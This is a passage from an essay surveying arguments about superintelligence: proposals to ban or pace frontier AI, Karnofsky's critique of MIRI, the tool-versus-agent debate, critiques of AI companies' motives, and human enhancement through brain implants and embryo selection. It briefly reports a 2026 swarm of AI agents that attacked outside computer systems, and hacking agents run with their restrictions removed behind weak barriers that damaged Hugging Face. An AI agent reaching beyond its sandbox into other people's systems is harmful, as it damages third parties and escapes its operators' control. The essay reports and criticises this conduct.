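Another reply is that rivals would not keep to a ban. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The strength of this reply depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Every state would have a motive to cheat if the winner of the race could control it, but if nobody could, cheating would be suicidal, and a government that understood this would have no reason to do it. Governments that disagree about the danger might therefore fail to reach a treaty even if one would benefit them all.

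A ban also has to define what it forbids. "Superintelligence" describes what a finished system can do, and developers may not know that until they have built it. Lawmakers could instead limit something easier to measure, such as chips. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal to own more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Treaties on nuclear weapons restrict enriched uranium in a similar way, but uranium does not become more powerful over time, while better methods let the same chips do more. If those methods cut the computing power needed for a given system by two-thirds each year, then after four years the permitted chips could do what used to take 81 times as many. The limit would have to keep falling, and it would soon affect universities and small companies that had no interest in superintelligence.

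Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, also expects superintelligence but objects to acting early. He told Wiblin that he worries about the power of companies worth $50 trillion, but he thinks democratic governments are meant to react to problems rather than anticipate them. That approach works only if people can repair the first serious failure, so his position depends on rejecting the claim that developers get only one attempt.

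### Pacing instead of stopping

Amodei himself wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In September 2026 he called for the industry to "pace the frontier", because AI was speeding up AI research and because of the incident with the swarm of agents. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, but argues that an extra year or two of alignment work now could greatly reduce the risk.

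Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers pacing to a pause because he thinks it would be a blunder to halt and then restart from a worse position. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. Amodei was more specific on 30 November, when he said that Anthropic will not use any model that advances the frontier for research that improves future models during the first 14 days after training it. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is also delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

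Olle Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate. He had already compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the new figures, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that a dangerous level of capability is six model generations away. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, far short of the year or two that Amodei says would make a difference. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Even that is an upper limit on the delay, because a company could keep using its older models for research while it waited.

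## Criticism of the organisations that pursue or predict superintelligence

Häggström criticises what Anthropic does. Other critics ask why companies and research groups talk about superintelligence at all, and some dismiss the forecasts because of the motives they see, although a forecast can be both self-serving and correct. An umbrella seller who profits from predicting rain may still be right. Criticism of conduct doesn't depend on the forecasts, because an organisation can be reckless, secretive or badly run whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence.

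### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

The most thorough early critic was Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. Writing for GiveWell (2010), he said that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that too many people laughed the subject off. But he did not consider the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a strong choice for donors. He gave his full reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012).

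The institute argued that a superintelligence would probably act to maximise a utility function, a formula that scores how good each outcome is. Researchers therefore had to work out a "Friendly" function, one that fits what people want, before anybody built such a system. Karnofsky made three main objections:

1. A "Friendly" superintelligence would still be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because nobody could test the theory by experiment first.
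2. The institute ignored a safer design, AI that gives answers without acting on them.
3. The scenario needed a sudden jump to superintelligence. If AI improved step by step, the earlier systems would change the world so much that safety theories from 2012 would be useless.

MIRI's leaders have since adopted something close to the first objection. Karnofsky argued against funding the institute because of the lack of testing, and Yudkowsky and Soares now cite the lack of a second attempt as a reason to ban superintelligence.

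Karnofsky also doubted that the staff could do their chosen job. He found few impressive endorsements, little willingness to face tests that might prove them wrong, and a belief in their own superior rationality that he thought they had not earned. They spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, 22 per cent of that year's budget. Some supporters told him that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would justify a donation. He rejected this reasoning, and noted that the institute's most prominent people did too.

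Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and largely agreed with the complaints about past competence. In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he answered the third objection by saying that the institute wanted to train specialists, who could drop any line of research that new developments made useless. In the discussion below it, he said he was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit the institute's finances. The board had reported the theft even though it expected donors to punish the institute for it.

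### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's second objection had the most influence. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one. In his account, a program of this kind works in two steps:

1. Calculate which action would best achieve a given goal, using the available data.
2. Show the user that action and its likely results.

Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents. Both work out which action to take, but an agent also carries it out. He expected advanced AI to consist of tools by default, as nearly all software did, and thought that a very capable tool could help researchers make agents safe. He argued that anyone who launched an agent to gain power over rivals would ignore safety theory anyway, so the remedy was security measures against unsafe launches.

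Yudkowsky replied that a lot of software already acts without human approval. A car applies its stability control automatically, and trading programs buy and sell faster than anyone could approve. He also doubted that people could check a very capable tool's advice. The full explanation for a Deep Blue chess move was a search through an enormous number of positions, and a patient offered a new protein as a cure for cancer might have to trust that it works.

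The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, added that agents would outcompete tool AIs in the market. If human review takes half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. Gwern also argued that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and how long to think about a problem. An agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions, so in principle it never has to do worse than one. Gwern makes a good case that agents perform better, but better performance does not make them safer.

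Eleven years after Karnofsky's essay, a forum discussion, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?*, ended without agreement. One participant thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because language models were more general than Karnofsky expected but "extremely non-agentic". Another thought companies would go straight to building agents unless somebody coordinated to stop them. The second view has held up better, since companies now sell models that browse, write software and run experiments by themselves.

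Karnofsky was right that a system could be very capable and still only answer questions, as the early chatbots did, but he was wrong to expect that it would stay that way. If a program keeps its calculations separate from its actions, a developer can easily make it a tool, and somebody else can just as easily turn that tool into an agent by replacing "show the answer" with "carry it out". His claim that tools are safer is still as strong as when he made it. The swarm of agents that attacked outside computer systems in 2026 could not have done so if it had only been able to give advice, and Bengio's Scientist AI is a new version of much the same idea.

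### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, said he now supported work on the risks of advanced AI. In 2012 he had wondered why so few experts shared the institute's concerns, and had guessed that they had strong counterarguments they didn't bother to publish. After moving to San Francisco in 2013 and talking to people in the field, he concluded that most AI researchers were uninterested in the question or afraid of looking unserious.

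A longer version, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, gives further reasons. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or mock Bostrom's book, but Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. No one Karnofsky heard from used the distinction between tools and agents to dismiss that problem. Deep learning had also made it harder to see how a system reaches its answers, and reinforcement learning made agents look easier to build than tools. MIRI had also become better run.

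These are good reasons to stop treating experts' silence as a rebuttal, but that silence does not show that the institute was right either. Karnofsky's later ties to Anthropic may also make readers suspicious, but he published his change of mind about five years before the company existed, so his interest in the company cannot explain it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he went on to join Anthropic, and he puts the odds that things go well at about even, however recklessly people behave. In an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president.

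### From building superintelligence to opposing it

The institute reversed its aim even more completely. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design features such a system would need. Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, quoted the institute's description of itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". Karnofsky recalled that its staff once seemed to think there was a real possibility that they would build AGI themselves, well before any other group.

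By 2011 the Singularity Institute's strategic plan had turned to solving theoretical problems, estimating risks, running a conference and recruiting supporters through the LessWrong website. The field then grew, and OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities set up safety teams. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, Yudkowsky's reaction was that the problem was harder than the others thought and that their clever solutions would fail. If nobody can make a superintelligence safe in time, the remaining option is to stop people from building one, and MIRI now campaigns for that.

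This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because the institute's leaders always believed that a superintelligence would be enormously powerful but lost confidence that anyone could control it. Their change of position on a ban is harder to explain. In 2012 Muehlhauser argued that governments could not enforce a worldwide ban, because nuclear weapons need rare materials, whereas AI research needs only "a few computers". Training a leading model now requires data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could count, so MIRI has a factual reason for changing its mind. Muehlhauser's argument will become stronger again if better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed.

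### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

Critics are most suspicious of companies, which now have far more money and influence than MIRI ever had. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), by James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that predicting superintelligence is mainly "a strategy for power". He thinks the prediction attracts money, because investors stop asking about ordinary profits when a company claims to be building humanity's last invention. He also thinks it distracts people from present harms, such as warehouse software that times workers' movements, the trauma of poorly paid content moderators, and facial recognition that identifies protesters. Finally, in his view, it lets executives present themselves as the only people responsible enough to handle the danger, which protects them from democratic control.

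His point about money is well supported. Nvidia bought a large stake in Safe Superintelligence although the company had earned no revenue, and a more modest goal would probably not have attracted that investment.

The charge of distraction is weaker. O'Sullivan's evidence is that governments have aimed their strongest measures at large future models, but he acknowledges that the American executive order of 2023 also covered civil rights, competition and labour, and that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The experiments measured public opinion, so officials and funders might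 still have been distracted.

O'Sullivan also argues that forecasters keep predicting that human-level AI is five to twenty years away, which is near enough to justify investment and far enough to postpone accountability. This describes much of the field's history but fits 2026 poorly. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast for AI that can replace the best researchers to 2027, so it will be easy to hold the group to account.

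Other critics think the companies want rules that keep out competitors. A licence that cost $10 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company with sales of $10 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up with sales of $10 million. In May 2023 Altman told the United States Senate that he favoured licences for the most capable models. Licensing would benefit companies that could easily afford the fee. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by applying the rules only to models that are very expensive to train.

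This charge conflicts with O'Sullivan's claim that the companies' role as guardians requires "minimal regulation". A company might want strict rules for rivals and weak ones for itself, but critics have to say which rules they expect it to support. If they count both strict laws and a lack of laws as proof that the companies got what they wanted, no evidence about laws could refute the charge.

### Alexander's reply

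In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), Alexander gave three arguments against the idea that companies invented the danger. One is that experts outside the companies worry just as much. He cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Seventy-two per cent wanted researchers to give AI safety higher priority.

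Researchers who care about the subject may have been more likely to respond to the survey, and the answers depend on the wording. In the previous survey, in 2023, the share who saw a risk of at least 10 per cent ranged from 38 to 51 per cent across slightly different versions of the question. Knowing how to train a neural network also does not make someone good at predicting extinction. But the survey clearly shows that the worry is common among researchers and not only in the companies' publicity. It also provides the expert support that Karnofsky could not find in 2012.

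Alexander's second argument is that some company leaders expressed these fears before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei had no job in the technology industry when he discussed the dangers with Yudkowsky and Karnofsky in October 2013, a discussion recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke of getting AI organisations to cooperate on safety. Alexander's third argument is that such a plot would be incredibly dumb.

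The history is strong evidence that Amodei is sincere, but a sincere belief can still be good for business. Alexander's own account shows that money influenced decisions at OpenAI. When an adviser Amodei had hired proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly kept asking how it would help the company raise money and win.

Probability theory can show how much a motive matters. A warning changes the odds that a danger is real by this rule:

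odds afterwards = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

If an executive who profits from talk of danger would give a warning 90 per cent of the time whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the warning is no evidence of danger. If 20 per cent of employees with a fortune to lose would resign in protest when the danger was real, and 2 per cent when it was not, each resignation multiplies the odds of danger by 10. Several resignations together are weaker evidence than this multiplication implies if the employees copied one another's opinions.

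These figures are invented, but Alexander also cites real cases. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026. Their sacrifices show that they believed what they said, though sincere people can be mistaken. Exposing an executive's motive can bring the ratio down to 1. A critic would have to show that executives warn more often when there is no danger than when there is to bring it below 1, which would make the warning evidence of safety.

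### Industry money behind the opposite message

Companies and investors also pay people to say that the danger is exaggerated. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorts more than 10,000 Twitter posts into nine lines of attack on people who warn about AI, such as the claim that they belong to a "doomer cult" or to the "woke left". All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation, which he announced in posts with 173 million views.

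Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or industry-backed political groups. One of those groups, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million for campaigns against strict AI laws. Critics accuse Brockman's company of frightening the public to get such laws, but he was one of the group's early donors.

Johnston looked for accounts that spread these messages, so his data cannot show what share of all criticism comes from the industry. A sudden rise after a major news event would also be expected if people were simply angry about the news. He found commentators with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who dismiss the fears as hype. He also grants that groups warning about AI are well funded and deserve scrutiny. Since both sides have funding, a reader who rejects every claim that someone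 paid to promote would have to reject both the warnings and the reassurances.

### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to help lead Google's research on AI ethics, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, look for the motive in the history of ideas. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they argue that seven overlapping movements drive the race to build AGI:

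| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People may and should use technology to move beyond present human limits |
| Extropianism | A strongly optimistic form of transhumanism from the late 1980s and 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | An intelligence explosion is coming, and people should help it turn out well |
| Cosmism | Intelligence should spread through the universe |
| Rationalism | People should train themselves to reason better, a view associated with LessWrong |
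| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority |

Gebru and Torres trace these movements to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human race by controlling who has children. Their clearest link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements also inherited the habit of ranking people by intelligence, and that believers excuse harm to people today by promising a utopia. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, traces the technology industry's utopian politics to similar roots in early transhumanism and cybernetics.

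One objection is that the label groups opponents together. Yudkowsky is a rationalist who wants governments to ban superintelligence, while other people in the bundle are racing to build it. Many effective altruists donate to malaria prevention. In 2023 the transhumanist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh accused Torres and Gebru of treating a varied set of thinkers as a conspiracy and overlooking the left-wing ones. Gebru and Torres can reply that the movements share members, donors and websites, which is true. But people with the same connections hold opposite views on building superintelligence, so we can't infer someone's view from those connections.

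The other objection is that an idea's origins do not determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and his fellow eugenicist Karl Pearson developed the standard way to calculate it. Machine learning researchers routinely use correlations, and Galton's politics do not make them wrong. People can still use history to decide where to look for prejudice. A proposal that AI should rank people by their worth would deserve the same suspicion as eugenics, but critics have to show that people advocate it now.

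Gebru and Torres make a better argument that does not depend on Huxley or any other intellectual ancestor. Like Blili-Hamelin and colleagues in their account of the six traps, they say that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, so they want developers to build systems with a defined purpose.

### Reckless conduct, whether or not the goal is reachable

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks superintelligence is out of reach but still wants someone to restrain AI companies. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he complained that Yudkowsky described the dangers of superintelligent machines without explaining how anyone would build one. He compared this to a lecture on fences for cloned dinosaurs. In his view, rationalists spent years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived, and after ChatGPT's release began asking what would happen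 *when* it did. One reader replied that if thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, somebody should be designing the fence.

Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". He says that many key technical innovations are missing, and that the companies get around this by claiming that their models will find them. He offers little evidence for his confidence. In his earlier essay he wrote that the best models struggled to write anything more advanced than basic demonstration programs, which was plainly out of date a year later. METR's finding that AI already speeds up Anthropic's research gives the companies' claim some support, though it does not prove that the missing innovations will come.

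Newport's criticism of OpenAI's experiments holds up much better. According to Newport, the company took ordinary AI agents, gave them dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many of them behind poor barriers to do well on a hacking test. The result was the attack on Hugging Face. He compares it to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one finishes a navigation challenge before it crashes. A reader objected that companies must test what their agents can do, because criminals and rival states will use similar ones. That is a reason to run such tests, but not where the agents can reach other people's computers.

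Newport and O'Sullivan disagree about why companies behave like this. Newport thinks sincere belief in superintelligence drives much of the irresponsible behaviour, though he allows that OpenAI's plan to sell shares may have played a part. O'Sullivan thinks the motive is profit. His main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. The episode shows that the board could not use its formal power to restrain the company, but it does not show what the employees believed.

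The same conduct is wrong for different reasons depending on whether the companies' forecasts are right:

| Conduct | If superintelligence is near | If it is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Testing hacking agents behind weak barriers | The company is careless with systems that will soon be far more dangerous | The company damages other people's computers for a test score |
| A board that cannot dismiss the chief executive | Nobody inside the company can stop a catastrophic decision | Nobody inside the company can stop ordinary misconduct |
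| Removing most of the best evidence from an outside assessment | The public cannot judge a threat to their lives | Investors and lawmakers cannot check a sales claim |

Critics who agree about how these organisations behave may still need to judge how likely superintelligence is before they can choose a remedy. Newport wants the companies to focus on useful products and follow ordinary research safety rules, which might be enough if their systems can cause only the sort of harm that hackers already do. O'Sullivan suggests, among other measures, that developers prove their systems safe before releasing them and that governments agree on limits to the most dangerous research. Many of the people whose warnings he distrusts also ask for these two measures.

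## How skeptics differ from transhumanists on augmenting humans

People who oppose superintelligent machines disagree about whether and how to augment humans. Yudkowsky, who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone, hopes that biotechnology will make people more intelligent. Other opponents would rather give people better tools, and some object to altering humans at all.

Intelligence augmentation means making people more capable with tools, such as notebooks and search engines, without altering their bodies. Human enhancement means altering bodies, brains or genes. Transhumanists favour enhancement because they think people should use technology to move beyond present human limits. That view does not commit them to building superintelligence.

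### What transhumanists want

In *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted in 2015), Julian Huxley described transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself" and argued that most people develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual capacity. His remedies were mainly better education, more beautiful towns, techniques for spiritual development and a policy to slow population growth. Most of these would not change anyone's body or genes. But he also wanted policy to aim at "quality of people, not mere quantity", which sounds sinister because he later became president of the British Eugenics Society.

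*A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces transhumanism's roots to the Enlightenment. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet wondered whether medicine could keep lengthening human life without a fixed limit. The modern movement took shape around 1990 in magazines and email lists, and in 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to make the movement more academically respectable.

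According to Bostrom, transhumanists want to make enhancement safely available to everyone. Their programme does not depend on superintelligence, because it also includes memory drugs, prosthetics, genetic tests on embryos and treatments for ageing. Some transhumanists expect a singularity, while others think AI will probably never cause a very sudden change. A transhumanist can therefore be skeptical about superintelligence.

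Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998), in *The Transhumanist Declaration*, hope to overcome ageing, "cognitive shortcomings", involuntary suffering and humanity's confinement to Earth. They want individuals to have wide personal choice over enhancement, and they care about the well-being of any future artificial intellects. The version that the movement's main organisation adopted in 2009 also calls for heavy spending to reduce existential risks. The declaration does not call for anyone to build a superintelligence.

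Ray Kurzweil wants superintelligence and expects people to become part of it. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that tiny robots will enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect the neocortex, the outer layer that handles abstract thought, to artificial neurons in data centres. He expects the first such connections in the 2030s, though nobody has built robots that can make them, and a millionfold expansion of human intelligence by 2045.

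The idea that people could themselves become superintelligent is older than Kurzweil's books. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent;
- a large network that does so together with its users;
- a connection between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

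Vinge thought that building on people would probably be easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

### Tools that leave the body alone

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept track of his working time for *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, such as looking up figures or plotting graphs to compare. He wanted computers to do this work while people set goals and judged results. If a computer did all the preparation instantly, he would finish his work at most 6.7 times as fast, because the other 15 per cent would take as long as before.

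Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He accepted that machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of the things people then thought only the brain could do, and he guessed that there might be 10 or 500 productive years before that.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer in California, had no such goal. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he argued that a person's ability to solve complex problems depends on language, tools, methods and training as well as on the brain. To illustrate this, he tied a pencil to a brick and had people write with it. They wrote slowly and badly, and he reasoned that a society with only such pencils would keep fewer records and think differently. His laboratory later developed the computer mouse and an early system of linked documents. Its staff used each tool to build the next, a slow form of recursive self-improvement carried out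 by humans.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who works in Engelbart's tradition, argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that designers can increase automation and human control at the same time. Siddarth and colleagues make a similar case in *How AI Fails Us*.

Chess shows both the promise of this approach and its main weakness. In 1993 Vinge suggested that tournaments should admit teams of people and computers. Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an open online tournament in which grandmasters with computers also played. People with computers kept their advantage over computers alone for perhaps ten or fifteen years, until the programs became so strong that a human partner had almost nothing to add.

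### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface turns activity in the brain into commands for a machine. The implants that give the fastest control work roughly like this:

1. A surgeon places electrodes in or on the part of the brain that plans movement.
2. The electrodes pick up how often nearby neurons fire.
3. The patient imagines moving a hand to follow a cursor on a screen, while software learns which firing patterns go with which movements.
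4. The software applies what it has learned to new activity, and the cursor moves as the patient intends.

In the simplest version, the third step fits the numbers in the equation

v = W · f

where f is the list of firing rates, v is the cursor's speed in each direction, and W holds a weight for every neuron and direction. If a neuron fires faster whenever the patient intends to move right, the software gives it a positive weight for rightward motion. Newer systems replace W with a neural network.

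In January 2024 Elon Musk's company Neuralink gave an implant with 1,024 electrodes to Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed below the neck in a diving accident. He used it to play chess and video games, and reached about 8 bits per second in cursor tests, close to what an able-bodied person achieves with a mouse. Later that year Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, described an implant that lets a man with motor neurone disease speak through a computer. It got 97.5 per cent of his words right at about 32 words a minute, or a fifth of normal conversational speed.

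Brain implants give people back abilities they had lost, but there is little evidence that they improve abilities beyond that. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, in a small group of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there. The patients' scores on memory tests rose by about a third. However, these patients had impaired memories, and no company has shown that an implant makes a healthy person think better.

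A faster connection might not help much either. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated that people type, talk, play games and solve puzzles at about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in around a billion. If thought is that slow, a healthy person with a keyboard already has most of the output speed an implant could offer. To raise intelligence, the implant would have to do some of the thinking, as Kurzweil imagines, and nobody knows how to connect artificial neurons to a brain so that they can do this.

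### Embryo selection

Embryo selection is closer to practical use. In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory. A technician takes a few cells from each embryo and reads the DNA. Software then calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants:

S = Σ βᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the number of copies of variant i that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and βᵢ is that variant's estimated effect, derived from studies of up to several million people. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

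The expected gain in IQ over picking an embryo at random is

G = E(n) · r · 15/√2

E(n) is how many standard deviations above average the best of n embryos tends to be. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. r is the correlation between score and IQ, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The √2 accounts for siblings differing less genetically than strangers do.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the possible gains in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). Their figures correspond to a score that explains half of the differences in IQ between people (r² = 0.5), far better than any score available then or since. With weaker scores the same formula gives much less:

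| Embryos to choose from | Shulman and Bostrom's estimate | Score explaining 15% | Score explaining 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10.3 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 13.3 | 7.7 |

Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, so better scores matter more than extra embryos. Most couples have few embryos to choose from anyway, and not every embryo leads to a birth.

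In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated the average gain at about 2.5 IQ points with the genetic scores then available. They also checked scores for height against families with many grown-up children, and in most of these families the child with the highest score was not the tallest. Scores have improved since. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that an American company, Heliospect, was promising an average gain of more than six IQ points from ten embryos and charging up to $50,000 to test a hundred. A gain of that size requires, by the formula, a score that explains about 15 per cent of the differences in IQ.

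All these gains are calculated, and nobody has measured the intelligence of a group of children whose parents selected them for it, because the few who exist are too young. The formula may also overstate the gains, because part of the scores' accuracy comes from the homes that parents with certain genes provide, which doesn't help anyone choose between siblings. In 2024 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised doctors not to offer polygenic embryo screening as a clinical service.

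Larger gains would need a technique that does not yet work in humans. Shulman and Bostrom describe turning cells from a selected embryo into eggs and sperm, combining these into new embryos, and selecting again. They estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of five rounds would raise IQ by up to 65 points. Researchers have bred healthy mice using eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has reported a human birth by this method.

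Steven Pinker was as skeptical about enhancement as he now is about superintelligence. In 2003 he argued that designer babies were too unlikely to worry about, because each gene for a mental trait has a tiny effect and may cause harm in other ways. He was right about the tiny effects, but polygenic scores get around this problem by adding up thousands of them. His point about harm still applies, especially to selection over many rounds, which would produce combinations of genes that no living person has.

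### Who favours machines, altered humans, both or neither

A person's view on building superintelligent machines does not settle their view on altering humans:

| | Favours altering humans | Opposes altering humans, or relies on tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Favours building superintelligent machines** | Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with them | Mark Zuckerberg, who wants to give everyone a superintelligence through devices such as glasses |
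| **Opposes building them, or does not seek them** | Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants more intelligent people instead | Engelbart's heirs, such as Ben Shneiderman, who want better tools; Leon Kass, Francis Fukuyama and Michael Sandel, who object to enhancement |

Zuckerberg has based his plans on tools, but he has not argued against enhancement. Kass, Fukuyama and Sandel wrote their main objections around 2000, when few people outside the transhumanist movement discussed superintelligence, so the table reflects their views on altering humans more than their views on machines. Shneiderman is in the same cell as these three for a different reason. He thinks good tools are a better use of engineers' time, whereas they think enhancement would damage something valuable even if it worked perfectly.

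Skeptics who doubt that anyone can build a superintelligence could belong in any of the four cells. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, who are grouped together under the TESCREAL label, agree about human enhancement but disagree about superintelligent machines.

### Whether human nature is worth preserving

Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, fears that mastery over human nature would strip work, sex, eating and the life cycle of their traditional meanings. He also defends what he calls "the wisdom of repugnance". Kass grants that revulsion is not an argument, but he thinks it can express a deep wisdom that people cannot fully put into words.

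Transhumanists reply that revulsion has a poor record as a moral guide. Bostrom quotes the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who observed in 1923 that almost every biological invention had at first seemed indecent and unnatural. Kass himself criticised IVF in 1971, seven years before the first IVF birth, and more than ten million people have now been born through it. Some revulsion, such as revulsion at torture, is well founded, but in such cases people can also name the harm.

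In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), the philosopher Michael Sandel argues that parents should accept children as gifts, and that choosing a child's traits encourages a desire for control that spoils this attitude. He also thinks successful people share with others partly because they know their talents came by luck. If their parents had chosen those talents, they might feel they owed others nothing.

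Yudkowsky answered objections of this kind by extending ordinary morality. He argued that if curing a sick six-year-old is good, so is curing a sick 60-year-old, and that there is no age at which it stops being good. He says the same about raising someone's IQ from 80 to 100 and then beyond. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for people who disagree. Under this test, anyone who thinks raising intelligence would be bad should say whether lowering it would be good. If they think both would be bad, they need to explain why the present level is the best.

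The reversal test works well against people who object to higher intelligence itself. It doesn't answer Sandel, who objects to parents choosing their children's traits and would object just as much if they chose less intelligence. But his argument also applies when parents choose schools, diets and music lessons, often with a strong desire for control, and he himself criticises the worst of this. His objection is stronger against an obsession with perfection than against a couple who would pick the embryo with a lower risk of asthma.

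### Whether rights and values would survive

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama warns that enhancement could lead to oppression. He argues that liberal democracy depends on something all humans share, which he calls "Factor X" but does not define, and that enhancement could destroy it. The legal scholar George Annas and two colleagues predict that enhanced people would regard unenhanced people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and they want to make inheritable genetic modification a crime against humanity.

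Bostrom agrees that enslaving or murdering either group would be an atrocity, but denies that better health or memory is likely to lead to one. People already differ enormously in ability, and democracies give a Nobel laureate and a person with a severe mental disability the same basic rights. This is a good reply to the claim that equal rights require equal abilities, but it gives less assurance that governments will respect those rights, which they have often ignored. American states forcibly sterilised about 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963. Transhumanists and their opponents both condemn such programmes, and the Declaration leaves decisions about enhancement to individuals.

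Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, also says that people could rightly call it a crime against humanity to build a potentially deadly superintelligent machine without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safeguards. On this point he wants the same sort of restraint that Annas wants in altering human genes.

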